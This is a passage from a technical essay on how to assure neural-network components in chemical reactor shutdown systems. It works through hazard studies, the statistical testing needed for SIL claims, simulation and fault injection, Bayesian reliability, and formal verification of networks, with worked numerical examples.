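C is the heat needed to warm the zone by one degree, Q is the rate at which the reaction releases heat, and k measures how quickly mixing carries heat into the rest of the vessel, which is at temperature T. A network estimates k from the readings. When the temperatures are steady, T_hot = T + Q/k. If Q is 10 kW and k is 2 kW per degree, the zone is 5 °C hotter than the rest of the vessel.

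If the stirrer then fails and the true k drops to 0.5, the network will still give 2 because it wasn't trained on such failures. With the vessel at 95 °C and Q unchanged, the estimate is 100 °C but the true temperature is 115 °C. The equation still balances, so checking conservation of energy wouldn't reveal the error. But k has a physical meaning, unlike a weight inside the network, so engineers could measure it in a mixing trial without a dangerous reaction. They could then make the software use a low value whenever the stirrer's power drops.

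### One rule in a HAZOP

Suppose a program learns this rule for the reactor: "Close the feed valve if the cooling water warms by more than 12 °C in the jacket." A HAZOP team can work out what the rule would do in each deviation without running any software.

| Deviation | Effect on the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Less cooling-water flow | The water warms more | Early shutdown |
| More cooling-water flow | The same heat warms the water less | Late shutdown |
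| Inlet thermometer reads high | The calculated rise is too small | Late shutdown |
| Deposits on the jacket wall | Less heat reaches the water | Late shutdown |
| No stirring | Heat stays in the hot zone | The valve may never close |

The team could list only general causes for a low estimate from the neural network. Here, each row gives a specific cause, the direction of the error and something to fix. If engineers verify the 12 °C threshold, the rule might fall into Class I of TR 5469, which existing standards cover.

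The rule is still dangerous, and its test score wouldn't show the danger. Suppose the stirrer was running in all 10,000 of the developers' records, including the 500 with a hot spot. The rule could classify all of those records correctly, and every held-back record of the same kind too.

Adding a few records of the missing case might not help. Rudin describes a common goal for learning short rules, which is to minimise

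share of records misclassified + λ × number of conditions.

With λ = 0.01, the program adds a condition only if it corrects at least 1% of the records. If the developers simulated 50 stirrer failures, a condition about the stirrer would correct only about 0.5% of the records, and the program would leave it out. The developers would have to give those records more weight, or an engineer would have to write the condition by hand. Either way, someone must first think of the stirrer, and the readable rule makes that easier because people can see that it relies on heat reaching the jacket.

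### When does a readable model stop being readable?

*Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Industrial Automation* (Kolonin and Dvortsevoy, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of interpretability. Local interpretability lets people explain a particular decision afterwards, as feature attribution tries to do. Global interpretability lets experts audit the whole model before it goes into service, which Kolonin and Dvortsevoy consider necessary for trusted industrial systems.

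Kolonin and Dvortsevoy propose models made of discrete states and the transitions between them. They tested the idea on a district heating network with 55 signals and 2,106 measurements of each. Even with every signal reduced to two or three levels, the network had 1,968 different states, so almost every set of readings was a new state. Splitting the signals into eight related groups left between 3 and 135 states per group. An expert could review that many, but might miss dangerous combinations of signals from different groups. Coarse levels can also hide limits, since 95 °C and 110 °C in a reactor might both count as "high" even if the limit lies between them. Kolonin and Dvortsevoy acknowledge that they have not yet built predictive models from these states or shown that the states are useful in practice.

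Large decision trees are often readable only one decision at a time. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) distilled neural controllers into trees with about 1,800 questions each. Anyone can trace a single decision through at most 15 of those questions, but an auditor has to check about 1,800 leaves. Each question also has its own threshold, so such a tree contains more numbers than the hottest-point estimator. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) argued that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

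Researchers disagree about how large a model can be before people can no longer read it. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. Billa and colleagues limited their trees to a depth of 6, which allows up to 64 leaves. In *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022), experts explored no more than two inputs at a time. Size is only one factor. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) also considers rule length and overlap, and *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) questions whether experts prefer shorter rules.

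The time available for a hazard study roughly limits how large a model the team can check. If a team needs five minutes per leaf, a tree of depth 4 with 16 leaves takes 80 minutes, and one with 64 leaves takes more than five hours. The tree with 1,801 leaves would take 150 hours, or about four working weeks, and the team would have to start again after retraining. About a dozen short rules or 16 leaves is therefore a sensible target for a model that people must understand as a whole. People can still check a tree with up to about 64 leaves piece by piece.

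A plant could also test readability directly. *ReShap* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people were shown a decision tree and situations from a video game, and had to predict which action the tree would choose. A plant could give its engineers a tree and a set of reactor states, including a stopped stirrer and a loose thermometer, and ask whether the tree would close the feed valve. If the engineers were often wrong, the tree would be opaque to them even if it was small.

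## How much can testing prove?

Testers can test a model without understanding it. They can give the hottest-point estimator twelve readings from an overheating reactor and check whether the feed valve closes in time. This test works equally well for a neural network and a readable decision tree. But a clean test record is convincing only if it is long enough and the tests resemble the emergencies the plant will have.

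### Counting demands without a failure

Suppose the shutdown fails on a fraction p of demands. Its chance of handling n independent demands in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want to rule out a given p choose n so that a shutdown this bad would pass no more than one time in twenty:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p.

| Claim | Probability of failure on demand (PFD) below | Failure-free demands | Years at one demand in ten years |
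|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 | 29 | 290 |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 | 299 | 2,990 |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 | 2,995 | 29,950 |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 | 29,956 | 299,560 |

The example reactor loses its cooling once in ten years, so its operating history can never support a SIL 2 claim. Even a hundred identical reactors would take thirty years to provide enough evidence. Flame detectors are much easier to test, because a laboratory that lit twenty fires a day could complete the number of tests needed for SIL 3 in 150 days.

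The 95% confidence means that a shutdown with a PFD above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that this differs from a 95% probability that the PFD is below the limit, which also depends on what the assessor believed before testing. The counts also assume that the shutdown never fails during testing. A SIL 2 test plan that allows one failure needs 473 demands.

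The network shares the SIL 2 allowance with the sensors, controller and valve. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) proposes giving an AI component part of the budget for random failures. In its SIL 1 example, the hardware and the algorithm each get half of the PFD limit of 0.1. A valve with a PFD of 0.005 uses half of the reactor's limit of 0.01. Even if the sensors and controller never failed, the network would need a PFD below 0.005, which takes 598 failure-free demands to demonstrate.

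The two figures behave differently, although adding them is convenient. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* points out that the standard's average PFD is mainly a hardware measure, which depends on fault detection, proof tests and repair times. More frequent proof tests therefore reduce the valve's contribution to the sum but not the network's.

If a function acts continuously and fails at a rate of λ per hour, its chance of running for T hours without failure is e^(−λT), so meeting the 95% requirement takes about 3/λ failure-free hours. For a rate below 10⁻⁷ an hour, that is about 30 million hours, or 3,400 years. Braband and Schäbe give 300 million hours for SIL 4 and note that such totals are hard to accumulate in practice. Even the limit for ordinary control systems, one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, takes about 34 years to demonstrate. The four years that ENEOS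 reports would be enough to demonstrate, at best, a rate of one failure in about 16 months.

These calculations assume that the tests are independent, that testers draw them from the demands that will occur in the plant, and that nobody changes the model. They also assume that the testers can recognise a wrong answer.

### When are 299 tests really one test?

A simulated runaway recorded every second for five minutes gives 300 sets of readings but only one demand. Each set differs from the last by a fraction of a degree, so a fixed network that handles one will almost certainly handle the next.

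Separate runs can have the same problem. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a failed stirrer causes one in five overheating events and that the network is wrong in all of those events, so its PFD is 0.2. If a tester picks one cause of overheating at random and simulates 299 variations of it, there is an 80% chance that the cause will not be the stirrer, in which case every run will succeed. The chance would still be 80% with 30,000 variations. Salako and Zhao describe this as the extreme case of positive correlation, in which the chance of a clean record is 1 − p however many tests there are.

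Work on aircraft shows how much a claim can depend on assuming that errors are independent. Pai's airport-sign system examines twelve successive images and accepts a sign if the network finds it in at least six. Pai allows the network to miss the sign in 10% of images. If those misses were independent, the system would overlook about one sign in 20,000, well within the target of one in 5,000. But successive images look alike. If the network misses certain signs in all twelve images and never misses the others, the system overlooks one sign in ten, 500 times the target.

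Pai therefore uses the independence assumption to set the requirement and rejects it for verification. The paper also derives the size of the test set from

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where ε is the permitted difference between the measured and true miss rates, and δ is the chance of exceeding it. With ε = 0.012 and δ = 0.001, the developers need 26,393 independent images. The number is large because they have to measure a miss rate of about 10% precisely, instead of just watching for any failure. Pai calls it a pessimistic figure that other methods might reduce. A chemical company could go from an accident target to a permitted error rate in the same way, but it would have far more trouble finding thousands of independent emergencies.

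### Do the tests match the plant's emergencies?

The operational profile is the list of demands a system will meet, with the probability of each. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, points out that a test profile that differs from the real one can bias the estimated PFD, and extra tests of the same kind don't correct the bias.

The stirrer example is extreme. If every test is run with the stirrer on, the network passes them all, and the testers report a PFD below 0.01 when the true figure is 0.2. If they draw tests in the right proportions, 14 are enough to reveal the problem, because the network would pass all 14 only 4% of the time. So the mix of tests can matter far more than the number. But to get the mix right, the testers have to know that a stopped stirrer causes a fifth of overheating events, and a reactor that overheats once in ten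 years provides hardly any data on that.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, offer a way to show where evidence is sparse. They divide operating conditions into situations, such as fog at dawn or dusk, and count successes and failures separately for each. To estimate the success rate, they add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each situation's counts, which keeps small samples from producing extreme estimates. Their results come from road vehicles.

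| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The pooled figure looks precise because it is based on almost 25,000 people, but it hides the poor result for foggy conditions. The fog result is also uncertain because it is based on 22 people. CUBICS then weights each situation by how often it occurs. For people, this gives the same overall estimate as pooling but about 21 times as much uncertainty, because it includes the uncertainty about results in rare situations and about how often those situations occur.

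For the reactor, each situation could combine a cause of overheating with a recipe and a seasonal cooling-water temperature. Four causes, three recipes and two seasons would make 24 situations. Showing a PFD below 0.01 in each one would take 24 × 299 = 7,176 failure-free tests, and every added condition multiplies that number. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this growth as a limitation. CUBICS also never gives old evidence less weight, and it can't account for a situation that nobody has listed, such as stirrer failure if the hazard study leaves it out.

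The right mix can also change after testing. Suppose a better network fails in 4% of stirrer failures and never otherwise, so its PFD is 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008. If an ageing gearbox raises the stirrer's share of overheating events to 40%, the PFD doubles to 0.016 and exceeds the reactor's limit, even though the network is unchanged. Deposits on the jacket wall or a new feed supplier could also make the network wrong more often within each situation. Changes in the mix and changes within a situation are both forms of distribution shift. Software that recognises unfamiliar readings during operation may detect the second kind, but a familiar fault may not look unusual when it becomes more common.

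### Simulating accidents with injected faults

Developers can't wait thousands of years for demands, so they have to create them. In fault injection, testers deliberately break something and watch how the system responds. For the reactor, a simulator could cut the cooling flow, slow the stirrer or make a thermometer read low, each at a random time and severity. It would then pass the twelve simulated readings to the network and record whether the feed valve closed before the runaway became unstoppable. If each run took a minute, 299 runs would take about five hours.

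*A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Software Reliability* describes statistical testing of the software that controls an experimental loop at the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho, done to estimate a failure probability for use in a risk assessment. The US nuclear regulator published the method in *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System* (Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues, 2017). The software was conventional, but one point from the work also applies to learned models. Whether software fails can depend on its past inputs and internal state as well as the latest readings. The estimator keeps no memory, so its testers can ignore internal state, but a network that carries information forward must be tested on whole accident sequences.

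Testers can run dangerous cases more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards. Suppose they give half of 300 runs to stirrer failures and see six wrong estimates there and none elsewhere. The raw failure rate is 6/300, or 2%. Weighting each half by its real share of demands gives

0.2 × 6/150 + 0.8 × 0/150 = 0.008.

The extra stirrer runs make the estimate more precise where failures are likely, but 0.008 is still a best estimate, not an upper limit at 95% confidence.

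Simulator error is harder to correct. If the simulator wrongly includes mixing after the stirrer stops, its hot spot will be cooler than the real one. A network trained on the same simulator will reproduce the error, so its estimates will match the simulated temperature and testers will record a success.

A simple calculation shows why more runs don't solve this. Suppose engineers believe there is a 90% chance that the network is sound, with a PFD near zero, and a 10% chance that it has the stirrer flaw and a PFD of 0.2. Let h be the probability that the simulator would hide such a flaw. After a very large number of clean runs, the probability that the flaw is still there is

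0.1h / (0.1h + 0.9).

With h = 0.05, this is 0.55%, and the average PFD is 0.0011, well within the reactor's limit. With h = 0.5, it is 5.3%, and the average PFD is 0.0105, slightly above the limit. A few real mixing trials that reduced h would therefore be more useful than another million simulations.

### Searching for a failure

Random tests can easily miss a small region of dangerous conditions. Search-based testing looks for it by measuring how close each run comes to breaking a requirement. An algorithm changes the conditions, keeps the changes that bring the run closer to breaking the requirement, and repeats until a run breaks it or time runs out.

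In *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, Song, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tried four such algorithms on nine simulated systems, most of them from vehicles, aerospace and energy. One was an exothermic chemical reactor whose output had to settle close to a target. In 100 random simulations, its conventional controller and three learned controllers met this requirement about equally well. Each algorithm then had 30 attempts to find a violation by each controller, with up to 300 simulations per attempt. Each found a violation by the conventional controller in at least 28 of the 30 attempts, typically within 36 to 57 simulations, but none found a violation by any of the learned controllers.

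Song and colleagues see the results across all nine systems as evidence that existing search methods aren't effective enough for learned controllers. The reactor result fits that explanation, but it would also fit if the learned controllers were safer. The study's tests on a car engine's fuel control show why a failed search is weak evidence of safety. One algorithm found a failure in a learned controller in all 30 attempts, after about seven simulations each, while two others never found one. A plant that relied on either of those two would have approved a controller with a fault that the first algorithm found easily.

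A search also covers only the variables that testers let it vary. It could find the estimator's stirrer flaw only if stirrer speed were one of them, though it might then find it quickly.

The failures found by a search can't be used directly to estimate the probability of failure on demand (PFD), because the search is designed to find failures. Zhao compares such testing to driving practice, where an instructor repeats the difficult manoeuvres, and acceptance testing to the driving exam. Repairing many faults may improve safety very little. Zhao cites a study of nine IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years. Removing a hundred of these faults prevents about 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Developers therefore need to consider how likely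 each failing case is in the plant, as well as how many they have fixed.

### Tests that need no right answer

Nobody knows the true hottest temperature for most combinations of readings, so testers often can't say whether an estimate is correct. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by comparing two outputs with each other. As *METTLE* (2018) describes, testers state a relation that should hold between related inputs and their outputs, and treat any violation as a fault.

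*Experience in engineering of scientific software* (2020) used the method on a program that schedules pumps on oil pipelines. If the pipeline has to deliver more oil, the pumping cost must not fall. If electricity becomes more expensive in the afternoon, the schedule should include less afternoon pumping. Testers could check both without knowing the best schedule.

One useful relation for the estimator is that raising a vessel thermometer's reading, with everything else fixed, must not lower the estimate. Three years of minute-by-minute records from four vessel thermometers would allow 6.3 million such checks. But the relation has to be true of the plant, and it may not hold for the jacket's inlet temperature. If the inlet water is warmer and the outlet temperature is unchanged, the water is absorbing less heat, so a lower estimate might be right.

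In the earlier example with two thermocouples, the model 1.2x₁ − 0.2x₂ fails such a test because raising x₂ by ten degrees lowers the estimate by two. The model x₁ and the average both pass, yet both leave the feed valve open when sensor 1 comes loose. All three violate a second relation, which requires that the estimate fall by no more than 3 °C if both sensors read 112 °C and one reading drops to 20 °C. Only the higher-reading rule satisfies it. *Datamorphic Testing* (2019) lists finding relations that reveal faults as one of the method's main difficulties. Here, the second relation comes from knowing that thermocouples fail, which a hazard study can supply.

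Coverage measures help testers find what they have left out. If they call each of the twelve readings low, normal or high, there are 531,441 combinations, which would take about a year to simulate at a minute each. A more practical goal is to cover every combination of levels for any two readings, so that at least one test has a slow stirrer with cold feed, for example. Coverage doesn't give a failure probability, because a test set that includes each combination once gives a common emergency the same weight as a nearly impossible one. Zhao makes the same point about language models, noting that a benchmark with broad coverage doesn't necessarily match actual use.

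### Can earlier evidence replace some of the tests?

Bayesian methods combine test results with what an assessor had reason to believe before testing. In the conservative version that Salako and Zhao use, the assessor makes only a limited statement about those beliefs, and the calculation uses the worst set consistent with it.

Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the network's PFD is at most 0.001. In the worst case, the PFD is exactly 0.001 with probability 0.9 and just above 0.01 with probability 0.1. After n failure-free demands, the confidence that it is no more than 0.01 is

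0.9 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ).

This reaches 95% confidence after 83 demands instead of 299. If the assessor starts with only 50% confidence, the same calculation requires 326 demands, so weak earlier evidence does not reduce the amount of testing needed.

The 90% confidence is hard to justify for a learned model. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, an assessor has that much confidence partly because the developers had to meet IEC 61508's requirements for SIL 3. The estimator's developers can't satisfy the standard's requirements for traceability and review, so they would need some other basis for such confidence. Proven limits on the network's output might provide it, but a low test error from normal operation wouldn't, because it is weak evidence of how the network would perform in an emergency.

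*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) gives an example of how slowly evidence accumulates without strong prior beliefs. Its figures match those for an assessor who initially considers every PFD from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n successes, that assessor's probability of at least one failure in the next m demands is m/(n + m + 1). After 4,602 successes, this is about 1% for the next 46 demands and 18% for the next 1,000.

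If assessors doubt that the tests are independent, a long run of tests without failures can eventually lower their confidence in a system. Salako and Zhao studied a target PFD of 0.0001, which the Sizewell B nuclear power station used for a hardwired backup protection system. In their analysis, when an assessor allows a 5% chance that test results are positively correlated, conservative confidence rises as failure-free results accumulate, peaks, and then falls towards zero. If the tests are independent and the PFD isn't exactly zero, a failure must eventually occur, so a longer run without one makes it seem more likely that the tests are too easy or that nobody is recognising the failures.

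This result depends on the assessor ruling out a perfect system. Salako and Zhao report that, in preliminary work, the problem was much smaller if the assessor gave some probability to a PFD of exactly zero. Even so, an assessor who sees a million simulations without a failure should ask whether the simulator can produce one.

Testing parts separately is another way to use limited evidence. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (2020) derives an upper limit on this probability for a whole software-based system from failure-free tests of its components, for use when the complete system isn't available for long tests. This could help with a shutdown made up of several programs, but not with the estimator, because its layers have no separate functions to test.

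### What is left after retraining?

Strictly speaking, retraining resets the count of failure-free demands to zero. Suppose the estimator fails on its 50th test and the developers retrain it. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* cites earlier work showing that it is more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair made no difference than to restart the count. With one failure allowed, the SIL 2 plan needs 473 demands in total, so the developers would have 423 left instead of 299.

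That assumption suits a program in which a programmer corrects one line, but it isn't cautious enough for a network, because retraining can make a network worse in states where it used to be accurate. If the first failure came on the 200th test, the same arithmetic would require only 273 more demands, mostly because the old network's successes would count toward the new one. It would be safer to require whichever number is larger for a retrained network.

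Evidence from simulation is easy to replace after retraining, because the developers can simulate several hundred new accidents overnight. The accidents must be new, because if the developers keep retraining until the network passes the same 299 accidents, those accidents have become training data. Evidence from operation is much harder to replace, and a plant that retrains its network every year will never have more than a year of it for any version.

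Standards allow some reuse of operating history. In *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, Schäbe and Braband (2015) explain that companies need proven-in-use arguments when they move an existing product into a different environment, and that the usual elementary models lead to very restrictive conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) offers a more flexible method for self-driving vehicles. If there is good reason to believe that a vehicle will be no less safe in a new area, its earlier record can reduce the testing needed there, although the benefit levels off as that record grows. An unchanged estimator moved to a second reactor of the same design would be a similar case, but the method doesn't yet cover software changes such as retraining.

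Plants also need to know which results belong to which network. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) proposes labelling each piece of evidence with its own version and the versions of everything used to produce it, so that a program can find outdated items. For the estimator, the labels should cover the weights, the training data, the simulator and the assumed mix of emergencies. If engineers discover that the simulator overstated mixing after a stirrer failure, they can find every test that used that simulator, including tests of a network that hasn't changed.

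## Can a network's behaviour be proved within limits?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to check every set of readings in a chosen region at once, including those no tester would think of, whereas a test checks one set at a time. After retraining, a computer can attempt the same proof on the new weights, so the plant doesn't have to spend years collecting new evidence.

An engineer starts by choosing an input region and an output property. For the hottest-point estimator, the region might contain every set of readings in which all four vessel thermometers show 110 to 130 °C and the other eight readings are within their normal ranges. The property might be an estimate of at least 110 °C. In the notation of *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), the task is to show that

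f(X) ∩ P = ∅,

which means that no input in the region X makes the network f give an output in the unsafe set P.

The verifier may prove that the property holds, find a set of readings that violates it (a counterexample), or run out of time. Engineers can feed a counterexample into the network and see the wrong estimate for themselves.

### An example by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. It has two hidden units and one output:

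h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ + 0.5), y = h₁ + h₂.

The claim to prove is that y stays below 0.8. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, carries the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity through the network.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 |
| h₁ | 0 | 0.4 |
| x₂ − x₁ + 0.5 | 0.2 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.5 |
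| h₂ | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| y = h₁ + h₂ | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Since 0.9 is above 0.8, the method can't prove the claim. But y can never reach 0.9, because that would require h₁ to be 0.4 and h₂ to be 0.5 at the same time. h₁ is 0.4 only when x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 0.2, and h₂ is 0.5 only when both inputs are 0.4. The bound is too high because interval arithmetic treats the two units as if they didn't share their inputs.

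A better method keeps the formulas. Neither sum in the table is ever negative, so both ReLUs pass their sums on unchanged:

y = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₂ − x₁ + 0.5) = 0.5.

The output is always exactly 0.5, which proves the claim.

### Units that can switch

The formulas cancel so neatly because neither unit switches on or off within the region. Now let x₁ range from 0.2 to 0.6, so that the difference d = x₁ − x₂ runs from −0.2 to 0.4, and take a different network:

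y = ReLU(d) − 2 ReLU(d − 0.2).

As d increases from 0, y rises to 0.2 and then falls back to 0. Suppose the claim is that y stays below 0.25. Both units can switch, so the verifier replaces each ReLU with a straight line that errs on the safe side. In this range, ReLU(d) is never above ⅔(d + 0.2), and ReLU(d − 0.2) is never below ⅓(d − 0.2). Therefore

y ≤ ⅔(d + 0.2) − ⅔(d − 0.2) ≈ 0.267.

This is slightly too high, and no other pair of lines gives a lower limit. The verifier can instead split the problem at d = 0. If d is negative, both units are off and y is 0. Otherwise the first unit passes d on unchanged, and ReLU(d − 0.2) is never below ½(d − 0.2), so y is at most d − (d − 0.2) = 0.2. In both parts y stays below 0.25, which proves the claim. In this method, called branch and bound, the verifier calculates a limit for each part, discards the parts it has proved and splits the others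 again.

Exact solvers can describe the switching directly. Suppose a unit receives a sum z between a negative number l and a positive number u, and gives the output h. The solver adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, with four conditions:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ua, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

These conditions force h to equal z when a is 1 and to equal 0 when a is 0. The solver then searches for values that satisfy the conditions for every unit but violate the property. If none exist, the property holds.

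Each unit that can switch may double the number of cases. Ten such units give 1,024 on-off patterns, 30 give about a billion, and all 64 of the estimator's hidden units would give 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Good limits rule out most patterns early, and fewer units can switch in a smaller region, so proofs usually take far less work than checking every pattern.

No known method can quickly verify every network. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that the problem is NP-complete, and computer scientists believe that no method is always fast for problems of this kind. One set of test problems in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, turns logic puzzles called 3-SAT into ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Each puzzle has a solution only if some input to its network produces a particular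 output, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every such puzzle.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The competition gives all tools the same tasks on rented computers of equal cost, with time limits that were typically between 20 seconds and 20 minutes. The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line limits with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding violations of 1,182. These are some of its results:

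| Subject | Parameters per network | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Power flow in electricity grids | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Photographs in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
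| Photographs, very large network | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The collision-avoidance networks are the best comparison for the estimator. Each has 300 units and five inputs, and the properties cover wide ranges of those inputs. The first attempts to verify them took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 tasks within a limit of about two minutes each. The estimator has only 64 hidden units and 1,505 parameters, but it has twelve inputs, and wide ranges for all of them could make the proof much harder. Halving each of the twelve ranges divides the input space into 4,096 parts, and halving them again makes almost 17 million.

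The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some tasks for the network with 138 million parameters were narrow, allowing only a single pixel to change. Only two tools could prove any properties of the drone controller, which has just 275 parameters. Ladner and colleagues also include tasks in which a program has rewritten a network so that it behaves identically but is harder to verify.

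Many of the competition's properties have close equivalents in a plant. The networks that predict the life of aircraft parts had to satisfy "if-then" rules, which require certain input ranges to produce a certain range of outputs, and rules about which way the output moves when an input changes. A rule of the second kind for the estimator, already used in metamorphic testing, is that raising a vessel thermometer's reading must never lower the estimate. Tests check this only for particular readings, while a proof would cover every pair of readings in the region. The proof has to compare two runs of the same network, which the competition's file format could not express until the version introduced in 2026.

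Verifiers can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer. The winner gave one, the fourth-placed tool gave 94, and one early prototype gave 955, partly because of a last-minute bug in how it reported counterexamples. These totals don't separate false proofs from faulty counterexamples, although a false proof is far more dangerous for a plant. A cautious operator would run two unrelated verifiers. The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

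Rounding is a smaller problem. Many verifiers' proofs assume exact arithmetic, while a safety controller rounds after each operation. Most engineers could allow for this by proving a slightly stricter limit, such as 110.1 °C instead of 110 °C, if they had worked out how large the rounding error could get. They would also need to verify the version of the network that the controller runs, since converting weights to a less precise format changes them.

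### Proofs about a controller and its plant

If the network controls the cooling valve, its output changes the reactor, which changes the network's next readings, so proving a limit on the output isn't enough. Verifiers therefore calculate a reachable set, which contains every state the plant could be in at a given time. They start with a range of initial states, find the range of valve positions the network could output, use equations for the plant to find the range of states that could follow, and repeat.

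Like the interval calculation, this one can give bounds that are far too wide if it ignores how quantities depend on each other. Suppose the example reactor is e degrees above 80 °C, and each minute the network applies a correction that removes half of e. If e starts between −2 and 2, it will be between −1 and 1 after a minute and almost exactly 0 after ten. But a crude verifier treats e and the correction as unrelated. It subtracts a correction between −1 and 1 from a value of e between −2 and 2 and gets a range of −3 to 3. The range grows by half every minute, and after ten minutes it runs from −115 to 115 degrees. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) describes earlier methods that similarly assumed the controller could produce its most extreme outputs in every state.

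Sasaki and colleagues report the results of four tools on 12 closed-loop problems involving cars, aircraft, robots, pendulums and a spacecraft. None involves a reactor or other process unit, so the results are only indirect evidence of what might be possible in a plant.

| Problem | Hidden units | Property | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 100 | Keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds | 0.1 to 3 seconds |
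| Small vehicle | 500 | Reaches a target within 10 seconds | 7 to 11 seconds |
| Robot, ordinary training | 128 | Avoids an obstacle and reaches a goal in 6 seconds | 2 to 7 minutes; one tool failed |
| Robot, training that allows for uncertainty | 128 | Same | 2 to 33 seconds |
| Drone | 192 | Reaches and holds a height within 5 seconds | 33 seconds and 58 minutes; one tool failed |
| Spacecraft docking | 512 | Stays below a speed limit for 40 seconds | No proof |

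The two robot results suggest that developers should think about proof before they train a network. Both controllers have the same structure, but the developers trained the second on sets of uncertain states instead of single points. One tool took 412 seconds on the first controller and 2.3 seconds on the second.

In the docking problem, simulations looked stable, but one tool's estimate of the reachable states grew too large to be useful. A failed proof is therefore not evidence that a controller is unsafe. Tools can also succeed by considering fewer starting states. One tool could prove the drone's property only after each starting range was shrunk to a hundredth of its width.

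Plants would add another difficulty because they run for a long time. The problem with the most control steps, balancing a pole on a cart, had 500. One tool solved it with the starting ranges narrowed to 40% of their original width. A controller that adjusts a reactor's valve every ten seconds takes 2,880 steps in an eight-hour shift.

Engineers can avoid following all those steps by finding a region that the plant never leaves. In the simple reactor example, every state between −2 and 2 leads to a state between −1 and 1. This one step proves that the reactor stays between −2 and 2 forever, as long as the equations hold. The competition that Ladner and colleagues describe includes 12 tasks of this kind for systems with two to six state variables. Each network contains both the controller and the system's equations. Three tools settled all 12 tasks, finding six of the safety claims true and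 six false. For a reactor, the equations would have to include the exponential rise of heat production with temperature, and the region would have to stay clear of the point where cooling can no longer keep up.

### What a proof leaves open

The usefulness of a proof depends on the property it proves. In the earlier example with two thermocouples, the model x₁ provably satisfies the rule "if both sensors read between 110 and 120 °C, the estimate is at least 110 °C". It still leaves the feed valve open when sensor 1 comes loose and reads 20 °C, because the rule doesn't cover that case. The model 1.2x₁ − 0.2x₂ fails the rule, since readings of 110 and 120 °C give an estimate of 108 °C. A verifier will quickly find that x₁ also fails if engineers think to change the condition to "if either sensor reads at least 110 °C".

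The estimator's most important requirement is that it never reads more than 3 °C below the true temperature, and this is also the hardest to prove. The true temperature isn't among the network's inputs, so the verifier needs an equation for it. Engineers could use the heat balance from the hybrid model described earlier, in which the hot zone is Q/k degrees hotter than the rest of the vessel. An estimator that always agrees with this equation, with k set for a working stirrer, would pass. If the stirrer then fails and k drops from 2 to 0.5, as in the earlier example, the equation no longer describes the reactor and the estimate is 15 °C too low, even though the proof is still valid.

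A careful engineer would let k take any value from 0.5 to 2. With the vessel at 95 °C, the hottest point could then be 100 to 115 °C, so the verifier would require the network to estimate at least 112 °C unless the other readings showed that k was high. If they didn't, the network would have to shut down a reactor whose hottest point might be only 100 °C. This would be useful to discover, because it would show that the plant needs another instrument and that more training wouldn't help.

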